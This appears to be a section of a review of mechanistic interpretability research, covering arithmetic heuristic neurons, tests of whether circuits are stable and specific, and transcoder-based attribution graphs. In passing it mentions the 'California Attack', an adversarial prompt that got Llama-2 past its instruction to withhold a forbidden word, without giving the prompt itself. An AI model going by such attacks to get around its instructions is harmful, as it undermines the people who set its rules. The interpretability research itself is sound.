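Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, argue that a bag of heuristics is more orderly than the name suggests. They looked for groups of neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one position (units, tens or hundreds). To test a group, they ran one sum but replaced that group's activations with those from another sum. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. When they copied only the units group's activations from the second sum into the first, the model answered 573, which has the hundreds and tens digits of the first answer and the units digit of the second.

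The swap did not always work this cleanly. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units group produced the intended mixture in 51% of additions, compared with 33% for the tens group and 68.5% for the hundreds group. The groups were also large. Together they contained an average of 60.3% of the neurons in a layer, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5%. Replacing many neurons makes an answer easier to change, but usually only the intended digit changed, which is good evidence that the groups have separate roles.

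Working digit by digit would be closer to the method taught at school, but that method also needs carrying. Baeumel and colleagues moved the units group from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, into 347 + 231. With a carry, the answer would be 582, but the model shifted mainly towards 572. It must therefore handle carries somewhere else, and the study did not find where.

To connect this with earlier work, they examined the 20 neurons most sensitive to each digit position in ten layers. Many followed the kinds of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues had described, and these neurons were usually in the group for the relevant digit. A neuron for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group, since it effectively detects a 9 in the hundreds place, and a neuron for even results was in the units group. They suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of digit circuits. This was a small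 check by eye, and the explanation cannot cover every case. For instance, a neuron for results between 150 and 180 depends on both the hundreds and tens digits.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chat model from Anthropic, also seems to combine rough and exact rules. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that it uses two pathways for addition, one that estimates the size of the result and one that works out its last digit. This differs from both the method taught in school and a collection of unrelated rules.

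### The same sums in symbols, words and code

Heuristics that depended on the exact form of "226-68=" would be of little interest, since users rarely write arithmetic problems this way. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three pretrained Llama-3 models the same problems as symbols, as word problems and as Python code, and ranked the important neurons separately for each form. The three lists overlapped most when they included only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one form.

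The researchers then looked at arithmetic problems that a model solved in one form but not in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

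Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from how strongly the shared neurons are active, not from the use of a different circuit. The result is consistent with that but doesn't establish what caused the failures. These neurons produce the answer, so copying their activity from a run that reached 158 would produce 158 even if the error had started earlier, for example because the model misread the word problem and passed on the wrong numbers.

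The labels were less stable than the neurons. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B fell into exactly the same families of heuristics in all three forms, though this is a strict test because a neuron can belong to several families. The average overlap between the three sets of families was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. An analyst who had seen only symbols would probably pick out the right neurons for a word problem but describe some of them wrongly.

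### Predicting the errors

An explanation in terms of heuristics should say where the model will go wrong, and this is where both the forbidden fact study and the arithmetic study are weakest. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, do better on a narrower task. They asked seven models, two of them trained to follow instructions, questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The correct answer depends on the sign of

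margin = (log of first number − log of second number) + (log of first unit − log of second unit).

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numbers contribute 1.96 in base-10 logarithms and the units contribute −2. The margin is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

A model could convert both lengths to a common unit and compare them, or it could weigh two simpler cues against each other, namely which number is larger and which unit is larger. Each cue is a heuristic under the paper's definition, because relying on it alone gives wrong answers for some inputs. The answer is easy when the cues agree, but a model that weighs them only roughly should make mistakes when they conflict and nearly cancel out. The models' accuracy did drop sharply for margins close to zero.

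The researchers then fitted simple formulas to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one answer over the other. For metric lengths with a margin of at most 0.2 in either direction, the true margin explained 2% of the variation in the model's preference, while a formula using only which number was larger and which unit was larger explained 76%. The heuristics therefore predict the model's behaviour well in cases where the model often fails.

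Sasaki and colleagues also intervened on the model. They trained a method to find directions in its internal vectors that represent the difference in numbers and the difference in units, then replaced the values along those directions with values from other questions. This changed the answers as predicted more reliably than doing the same with the two converted lengths. The trends also held for the other models and units. The researchers did not identify the heads or neurons involved, so this is a good account of which rule the model follows, but not of which components carry it out.

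### Whether larger models use cleaner mechanisms

Messy heuristics may be a weakness of small models. In the forbidden fact paper, Tony Wang and colleagues use the California Attack to suggest that Llama-2 may not be very capable, in which case stronger models might have simpler mechanisms. They found no version of the attack that worked on Llama-2-70b-chat, and they give two possible explanations. The larger model may have better heuristics or cleaner circuits, or they may not have tried hard enough. They had found the attack by studying QK circuits by hand, which they did in detail only for the 7b model. The 70b model was awkward to run with their tools, so they only tried variations on earlier prompts. They also had no success with ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, whose internals they could not access.

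The attack carried over to the 13b model without a new analysis, so its failure on 70b is weak evidence of a real difference. The number of suppressors is nearly the same in all three sizes, so it provides no evidence of a difference.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) covers Pythia models, a family of different sizes trained on the same data, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It reports that larger models need more components for a task but follow the same overall algorithm. Makou and colleagues found that the share of connections in a circuit fell from about 30% in the smallest Pythia model to about 3% in one with 1.4 billion parameters. Because the larger model has far more connections, a smaller share does not mean a simpler circuit. The larger model's circuits also reproduced its predictions less closely, diverging from the full model's output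 by between 0.51 and 0.65, compared with about 0.25 for the smallest model.

The design of the attention heads may matter more than size. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention. In this design, several heads share the same keys and values. Venkatesh removed heads one after another, most damaging first, and counted how many it took to do 80% of the possible damage to a task:

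| Task | Pythia | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 2 to 5 | 1 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 22 to 28 | 2 to 6 |
| Recalling facts known to every model in the family | 50 to 135 | 1 |

The row for repeated sequences omits the smallest Pythia model, which could not do the task. Venkatesh concludes that large modern models may be easier to analyse than people assume, because most use grouped-query attention or something similar.

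There are good reasons to doubt this. Removing one set of shared keys and values disables every head that uses it, which is seven heads in Qwen2.5-7B, so the two columns do not count the same thing. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both names and facts is in the first layer. A part that both tasks need that early may do general processing of the text, in which case removing it breaks the model without revealing how it does either task. Venkatesh also acknowledges that the two families differ in training data and other respects. Llama-2-70b also uses grouped-query attention, unlike the 7b and 13b models, yet has about as many suppressors as they do.

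Behavioural evidence is a little more favourable to large models. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asked models to compare entities on some numerical property. A model's choice sometimes followed the numbers it gave when asked for them directly, and sometimes followed surface cues instead. Choices tended to follow the numbers when these were far apart, much more so in the larger models. These models still used shortcuts, but more often when their knowledge would not settle the question.

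Extra capacity can also make a shortcut easier to learn. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained two small transformers to continue abstract patterns such as ABA and ABB. The 12-layer model became accurate sooner, but it showed no sign yet of a general mechanism that works for any symbols. That mechanism appeared only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. The 2-layer model took longer to become accurate but had the general mechanism by then.

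The largest models that researchers have examined for arithmetic still use heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues report similar results for Llama3-70B and the 8B version. In tests by Baeumel and colleagues, swapping a digit group in an addition produced the intended answer in 15% to 33.5% of cases in Llama 3 70B, compared with 33% to 68.5% in the 8B model. The swap may have covered less of the mechanism in the larger model, but these results give no evidence that its digit circuits are easier to separate.

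## Testing whether the circuit is stable, specific to the task and unique

After listing and describing a circuit's components, the analyst still has to test the circuit as a whole, usually by measuring its faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour. But a faithful circuit may include parts that do nothing, parts that are needed for every task, or parts that a second run of the same search would replace with others.

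### Statistical tests of published circuits

In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit and the whole model should be equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: with the circuit removed, the remaining model's performance on an input should be unrelated to the whole model's performance on it.
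- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection that the researchers had added at random.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two were deliberately built into small models, and these behaved as expected on the tests. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed all three tests. One was the indirect object circuit, and the other picks a plausible end year for an event that began in, say, 1973.

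Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect object circuit and about 50% of those in the year circuit without making either circuit less faithful. Kevin Wang and colleagues had reported that all 26 heads in the indirect object circuit were needed. Both results can be true, because a head may be needed even if many of its connections can be removed.

The circuits were still far from arbitrary. Both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. Removing either of them also did more damage than removing an equally large random set from the rest of the model. However, when the researchers substituted activations from a corrupted prompt instead of setting them to zero, removing either circuit did more damage than removing every connection in the model. One possible reason is that replacing everything reproduces the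 corrupted run, whereas replacing only the circuit mixes two runs. The amount of damage alone is a poor measure of a circuit's quality.

Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders also argued in 2024 that the standard scores for circuits are not robust. Makou and colleagues cite their work for two problems: faithfulness depends on how the analyst ablates the rest of the model, and a good average can hide failures on individual inputs. The first problem persists in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), where zero ablation and substitution from other inputs disagreed completely about the same neurons.

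### Measuring consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, add two requirements. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts recur across examples of the task. It should also be specific, meaning that removing it harms that task more than removing another task's circuit would.

To test this, they build a separate circuit for each example from the highest-scoring 10% of components. The task circuit then consists of the components that appear in at least half of these per-example circuits. They use three measures:

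reuse = average over examples of (components of the example's circuit that are also in the task circuit) / (all components of the example's circuit)

specificity gap = accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is removed − average accuracy lost on it when each other task's circuit is removed

Jaccard overlap of two circuits = number of components in both / number of components in either.

Suppose three examples of a task have the circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e} and {a, b, f, g}. Components a, b and c appear in at least two of the three, so they form the task circuit. It contains 3/4, 3/4 and 2/4 of the components in the three circuits, so the average reuse is 67%. If another task has the circuit {a, b, h}, the two task circuits share two components out of four, and their Jaccard overlap is 0.5. If removing {a, b, c} lowers accuracy on the first task by 60 points and removing {a, b,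 h} lowers it by 55, the specificity gap is 5 points. The circuit matters to the first task, but it reveals little about how the model does that task in particular.

### Components recur across tasks, and neurons hardly recur at all

Li and Subramani studied six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard. They used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in a pretrained and a chat version, and Qwen3-4B. For each task they built circuits from 1,000 examples and measured accuracy on 200 others.

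The researchers ranked the parts with two fast approximations to activation patching. Both multiply the change in a part's activation between two prompts by an estimate of how sensitive the answer is to that activation. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages this sensitivity over several points between the two prompts. Relevance patching (RelP) computes it with modified rules meant to approximate real patching more closely. They ran each method on whole components and on individual neurons in the MLP layers.

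| Parts and method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Component circuits are therefore consistent but barely specific, and neuron circuits are the reverse. Using mean ablation instead of zero ablation did not change this pattern. Chat training made little difference to the component circuits. Under EAP-IG, the gap went from 0.4 points in the pretrained Gemma model to 1.1 in the chat version, and from −0.6 to 0.2 in Llama. The RelP average of 5.4 comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which each had a gap of about 13 points. The gaps in the other three models were between about −1 and 1.

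Results for some tasks differed from the averages. Removing the neuron circuit for indirect objects left accuracy on that task unchanged. Several models were not far above chance on the logic task, so removing a circuit could not lower their accuracy much. Addition gave the best evidence that some components are specific to one task. When Li and Subramani removed only the components in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%.

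Li and Subramani also tested features, units that a second model is trained to extract from the activations, in the pretrained Gemma model. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model and at least 91% for components on every task. Features were about as specific as neurons. The indirect object task again gave an odd result. Removing the 256 features shared by most examples left accuracy at 100%, whereas removing each example's own top features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ from one example to the next. On this task, searching for recurring features therefore missed the ones that select the name.

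### Why component circuits look alike

Much of the overlap comes from treating a whole MLP layer as one component. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP layers, so the top 10% is 24 components. On addition, nearly all of the components EAP-IG selected were MLP layers. Any two sets of 24 layers chosen from 26 must share at least 22, so such circuits will overlap heavily regardless of what the tasks have in common. In Llama 3.2 3B, the per-example circuits for addition contained all 28 MLP layers. Removing that many layers would damage almost any task, as it did in GPT-2 small.

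This also weakens the evidence that the circuits matter to their tasks. Li and Subramani compared removing each circuit with removing a random set of components from outside it, with the same size and mix of heads and MLP layers. On average, removing the EAP-IG circuits eliminated 56% more of the original accuracy than removing the random sets. But Llama's addition circuit contains every MLP layer, so the random set could not have had the same mix. In the RelP circuits, which contained fewer MLP layers, the difference was only 11%.

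Li and Subramani suggest that the overlap could instead be a property of the models, not a failure of the method. Training may produce general operations that many behaviours use, such as retrieving an item or binding a property to an object. These could help a model generalise, and the shared components would then be worth studying for their own sake. In the pretrained Llama model, the six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. One of the three shared heads attended mostly to the start of the text, and the other two attended to the relevant words in every task.

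Merullo and colleagues found that the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects, and interpreted this as a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani point out that the shared heads might be needed for every task. The two readings are compatible, but each limits what an analyst can conclude from shared components. To tell them apart, the analyst has to include unrelated tasks in the comparison. An engineer who edits a component to change one behaviour has the same problem, because the edit may change others.

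The study covers models with up to 4 billion parameters and tasks with short answers. Larger models might have enough capacity for circuits that are both consistent and specific.

### How much the result depends on the data and the method

Circuit searches average each part's score over many prompts and keep the parts with the highest averages. If the scores vary a lot from prompt to prompt, a different sample of prompts can produce a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 small by patching every connection exactly, one indirect object prompt at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its average. With edge attribution patching, which approximates these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the average, so the approximation adds noise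 of its own.

They then repeated the whole search on bootstrap samples, which are new datasets of the original size, drawn at random from the original data with repeats allowed. Across three models and three tasks, circuits from 100 samples had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.561. The overlap was higher for freshly generated prompts (0.790) and for paraphrases (0.799), though the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for one task.

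Surprisingly, bootstrap samples gave less stable circuits than new data. This is probably because a large bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original examples and repeats others, so it behaves like a smaller dataset. If so, collecting more prompts should make the circuits more stable. The circuits from the bootstrap samples also matched the model poorly, giving different answers from it on 44% of inputs on average. Llama-3.2-1B gave less stable circuits than GPT-2 small, and chat training made little difference to stability.

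The circuit found also depends on the search settings. On the year task, Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the search on the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B. One of the resulting circuits had an overlap of only 0.086 with the most typical of the seven. The two circuits differed from the model's answers on 20% and 19% of inputs, so their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. On the indirect object task, the lowest overlap was 0.071, but all seven circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs, so they look more like the results of failed searches than rival explanations.

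Li and Subramani found that the method used to find a component circuit can affect the result more than the task does. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. The number of MLP layers that each method selects probably explains part of this difference.

Some of the instability may come from fast approximations rather than from circuits in general. Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG with ACDC, a slower method that tests connections by actually patching them and discards those whose removal changes the output least. In the larger Pythia models, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%. But extracting 75 circuits with ACDC took about 736 hours on graphics processors, even though the models were far smaller than most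 chat models.

### Circuits for single prompts

Scores can also vary because the model handles some prompts differently from others. Averaging the scores hides this difference, which is a result worth reporting.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a separate circuit for each prompt. When an attention head attends to a token, they split the output of every earlier component into pieces along the directions that the head's QK circuit reads. They remove the most influential pieces one by one until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the attention. They then do the same for the heads that sent those signals, working back towards the input. The method does not require a second prompt for comparison.

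On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups. One covers sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave", where the answer is the first name, and the other covers sentences that have "John and Mary" instead, where the answer is the second name. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed a larger number of smaller groups, which followed the wording of the template.

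The difference in GPT-2 small appears in L9H9, one of the name mover heads. When the answer is the second name, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and L9H9 uses this signal to find it. When the answer is the first name, that signal would point to the wrong name, and L9H9 relies on more general cues about repetition and parallel structure. L9H9 is a name mover in both cases, but a single explanation of why it attends to the name would be wrong for about half of a balanced dataset. Franco and colleagues found something similar in a multilingual model, which used the same components for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task, with signals that were partly specific to each language.

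The descriptions of the signals are only suggestive, because a language model wrote them. By the researchers' statistical criterion, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, but only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. The method also does not trace what caused an MLP layer to send a signal.

A circuit for one kind of prompt might still work on another, even if the signals differ. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests this on 136 pairs of task variants, drawn from four tasks and three models. One variant, for example, adds a third person to the indirect object task. A circuit found on one variant often failed on the other. Sometimes only one of the two circuits failed, which could mean that one variant's mechanism contains the other's. In some pairs, including indirect object pairs in all three models, each circuit failed on the other's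 variant, which is much stronger evidence of separate mechanisms. The study also mixed two tasks in one dataset, and existing search methods merged their mechanisms into a single circuit. An analyst who writes a varied dataset could produce such a merged circuit without noticing.

### Different circuits with the same function

Makou and colleagues found the opposite case, in which circuits look different but do the same job. They studied a copying task in five Pythia models. The model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then some other words, then "A B C", and should continue with "D". They drew the words from four bands, from rare to very common in the training data, and added a mixed control group. Three independent samples per group gave 75 circuits across the five models.

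In all five models, circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, so the circuits appeared to be specialised by word frequency. However, the difference was about as large as the variation between repeated runs. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands.

Several tests then gave no reliable sign of separate mechanisms:

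- Connections found in only one of the five groups achieved nothing alone. When the researchers added them to the connections shared by all groups, accuracy on the other groups rose by 81% to 97% as much as on the group they came from.
- In models above 70 million parameters, connections found in at least three groups closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the fully shared connections and the complete circuit.
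- In the same models, the researchers replaced the internal state at the last position with one from a prompt in another band. The output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

Such results could also mean that the tests cannot detect specialisation. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or using a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six models, ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different parts. The circuits that the same procedure found for different rules had an overlap of only 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated runs on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

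Calling the circuits "interchangeable" needs some qualification. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found on more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute the difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the others' connections. The tests also keep or remove a connection at all token positions at once, so they could miss mechanisms that use the same connections at different positions. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the same models gave broadly the same result, but did not show the same pattern in circuit size.

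These findings fit with those from the study of task variants. That study changed the form of the task, whereas Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were. In both studies, the useful evidence came from running each circuit on the other circuit's prompts, because circuits can differ in structure whether or not they differ in function.

### Why there can be many faithful circuits

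Self-repair is one reason why several circuits can do the same job, since a search may keep either a component or its backup. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves more generally that circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to one task. The argument starts from superposition and the additivity of contributions. Suppose four connections add 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the correct answer's lead over its rivals. The first and last together add 5, and so do the middle two, so two circuits with no connections in common produce the same lead. The number of subsets of connections grows so fast with the size of the model that near-matches become unavoidable. If the lead is large enough, the small differences between them do not change the answer.

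This proves that such circuits exist, but not that a search will find them or that each one corresponds to a separate route that the model uses. In the intact model, all four connections in the example are active at once, and the analyst chooses which two to call a circuit. Faithfulness alone therefore cannot justify calling a subset "the" circuit for a task.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* measures how often alternative groups of neurons occur in pretrained models from three families answering questions in ordinary language. It tests every subset of the group of neurons that a study would normally report. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. An analyst who wants a well-defined circuit should therefore probably start with prompts that the model answers confidently.

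### Scoring components or connections

A circuit diagram shows components and the connections between them, but many studies test only the components. Suppose a search keeps the connection from head A to head B and discards those from A to C and D. In edge-level scoring, only the connection from A to B carries its normal signal. In source-level scoring, all of A's output stays intact, including what it sends to C and D, because A is part of the circuit.

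Makou and colleagues applied both edge-level and source-level scoring to the connections shared by all five groups in the copying task. Source-level scoring gave higher accuracy in every model, by 22 points in the smallest and 85 in the largest. In Pythia-1.4B, a set of connections with about 12% accuracy under edge-level scoring appeared almost perfect under source-level scoring. They recommend edge-level scoring as the main measure, with the source-level score as an upper bound.

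The appropriate score depends on the claim. The indirect object study kept or ablated whole heads, which fairly tests whether the chosen heads are enough but doesn't test the proposed connections between them. Tony Wang and colleagues listed suppressors without proposing connections between them, so scoring individual connections would become relevant only if someone traced the inputs to those suppressors.

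### A checklist

The 35 suppressors in the forbidden fact circuit come from scores averaged over prompts, so ranking the components separately for each prompt would show whether the same ones act on every fact. Removing the suppressors while the model does unrelated tasks would show how specific they are to prohibitions. If they perform general copy suppression, removing them should also make the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

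The list below combines the tests above with advice from Makou and colleagues and from Méloux and colleagues. Makou and colleagues suggest at least three repeated runs, or five for models with a billion parameters or more.

| Test | What to do | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Random control | Compare removing the circuit with removing random parts of the same number and type | The damage may come from losing that much of the model, whichever parts they are |
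| Minimality | Remove the weakest connections and score the circuit again | The circuit contains parts that the explanation does not need |
| Consistency | Build a circuit for each prompt and measure reuse | The task circuit is an average and may describe few individual prompts |
| Specificity | Remove the circuits of unrelated tasks and compare the damage | The circuit is mostly general machinery and does not explain this task in particular |
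| Resampling | Repeat the search on new or bootstrap samples and report the overlap | Single parts depend on the sample, so only those found in most runs deserve an explanation |
| Change of method | Use a second ranking method and a second kind of ablation | The result holds only under particular settings, which the analyst should state |
| Transfer | Run the circuit on reworded prompts and other variants of the task | The model may use another mechanism there, or the circuit may lack a part that the variant needs |
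| Edge-level score | Keep only the connections that the circuit lists | The components may be right, but the proposed connections do not account for the behaviour |

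## Changing the units: learned features and sparser models

Tony Wang and colleagues suggest that the suppressors in Llama-2 may look untidy because heads and MLP layers are the wrong "basis" for describing the model. In mathematics, a basis is a set of directions for describing vectors, and a good choice makes the description shorter. For example, the vector (3, 4) becomes (5, 0) if the first axis points along it, leaving only one non-zero number. The researchers use the word more loosely, for any way of dividing a system into parts. They compare the problem to decompiling machine code compiled from Haskell into C++. The two languages organise programs very differently, so the C++ would probably be hard to follow even if the Haskell original was short and clear.

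If the researchers are right, two of the obstacles could come partly from the choice of units. When a model divides an operation among ten heads, the analyst has ten components to explain, and each will seem to work differently because it performs a different part of the operation. Better units would help less with rules of thumb that fail, since the California Attack changes the model's answer however the analyst describes the mechanism. The researchers also leave open whether there is any basis in which advanced models are easy to understand.

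### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to find the overlapping directions in which, under the superposition hypothesis, a model represents its concepts. To train one, researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and save the vector *x* at one place in the model for every token. The encoder multiplies *x* by a learned matrix and sets negative results to zero, which gives an activation for each of thousands or millions of features. The decoder multiplies each activation by a learned vector for that feature and adds up the products to get a reconstruction, *x̂*. Training adjusts both parts to reduce

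loss = (squared length of *x* − *x̂*) + λ × (sum of the feature activations).

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, the second rewards using few features, and λ sets the balance between them. The feature vectors usually keep a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink the activations just by lengthening the vectors. To interpret a feature, the analyst reads the passages that activate it most and gives it a label, such as "Texas".

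A sparse autoencoder describes what a vector contains, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has the same design, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and is trained to reproduce the layer's output. It therefore approximates the layer's computation, which lets the analyst follow how features in one layer affect features in later ones.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A feature that matters over several layers then needs to appear only once in the circuit. The sparsity penalty levels off for strongly active features, so it mostly limits how many features are active rather than how strongly they activate. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

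Replacing all the MLP layers with a transcoder gives a "replacement model". For the 18-layer model, the replacement built with the largest transcoder had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones. Even so, a model that differs this often from the original is a poor basis for explaining it. Errors in early layers can also grow in later ones.

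### Building an attribution graph

To get closer to the original, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. An attribution graph takes five steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, save its attention patterns and rescaling factors, and hold them fixed.
2. Replace each MLP layer's output with the transcoder's version, and add the difference back as an error node. The result now matches the original's output exactly.
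3. Draw a connection from every active feature, token embedding and error node to each later feature or output logit it affects. Its strength is the source's activation times the weight between the two.
4. Remove the parts with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. Group related features by hand and label the groups.

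When attention and rescaling are held fixed, a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming connections. First-order patching similarly separates effects by holding fixed whatever would otherwise change in response.

The error nodes guarantee the exact match in step 2, so the match is no evidence that the replacement uses the same mechanism as the original model. A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and the analyst has to test it by intervening on that model.

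### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could have memorised this answer, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-name features then both support "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut to "Austin" that does not go through Texas.

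To test this, the researchers intervened in the original model, setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model give answers that were not capitals. The researchers also replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

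The changed answers are the best evidence here, because the technique holds activations in earlier layers at their altered values, which makes some of the effects on other features agree with the graph by construction. Swapping in a place that was not a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention, perhaps because its features fit the circuit less well.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

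Features ease the problem of heterogeneity, since a group labelled "Texas" has a much clearer role than a head that does several unrelated things. But the work is still spread over many parts. A pruned graph often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and the simple diagram of Dallas, Texas and Austin exists only because people grouped the features. The graph also reveals a rule of thumb the model uses on this prompt, but not which other prompts the rule would get wrong.

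### Limits of attribution graphs

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint report on replicating the method, with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. They built versions for small open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and reproduced many of the original findings. They also found that error nodes are often so prominent that they block the tracing of important circuits. An error node has no incoming connections, so a path traced back to one stops there.

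Imitating the model's output more closely does not necessarily solve this. The joint report describes further training a set of GPT-2 transcoders to match the original model's predictions. The divergence from those predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score, which measures how much of the computation the features capture, also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

The graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend where they do, though they include the information the heads move between positions. For example, Ameisen and colleagues prompted the 18-layer model with "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, but the researchers suspect that it mattered by directing attention, an effect the method ignores.

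This is a serious gap for the forbidden fact task, where the unsolved question was why the suppressor heads attend to the forbidden word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, a July 2025 paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, extends the graphs to explain attention patterns through pairs of features. It makes progress, but the attention circuits it finds are usually not simple, because the computation is spread across heads.

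Each graph also covers only one prompt. It can show how the model computes 57 + 39, but not how the model adds numbers in general, so the joint report compares the graph to an execution trace of a program rather than to the program itself. Combining graphs from many prompts could help, though Li and Subramani's finding that feature circuits are specific but inconsistent suggests this won't be easy.

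Finally, transcoders can break up geometric structure. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix, a spiral on which a model can add by rotating. Attribution graphs of addition contain features that act like entries in a lookup table, each for a particular combination of inputs. The training loss rewards a transcoder for preserving information, but not the shape in which the model stores it. A transcoder could therefore make one general rule look like many special cases, and an analyst might conclude that the model relies on heuristics more than it does. Transcoders cannot be the source of all the arithmetic heuristics, because Nikankin and colleagues found theirs in the model's own neurons.

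### Interference weights

Instead of tracing one prompt at a time, researchers can read the weights between features directly, because these are the same on every prompt. However, some of the weights may not belong to any useful circuit. Features affect one another through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so their directions have to overlap. For instance, three arrows in a plane cannot all be at right angles to one another. If they are evenly spaced, each pair has a dot product of −0.5, and activity along one arrow always registers on the other two. Two features can therefore have a large weight between them even if the connection is not useful to the model. Such a connection is called an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

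In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson identified specific interference weights in a trained transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The transformer has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on its MLP layer and calculated the weight of every connection between tokens, positions, features and output logits. This expanded the model about a hundredfold, to roughly 331 million weights.

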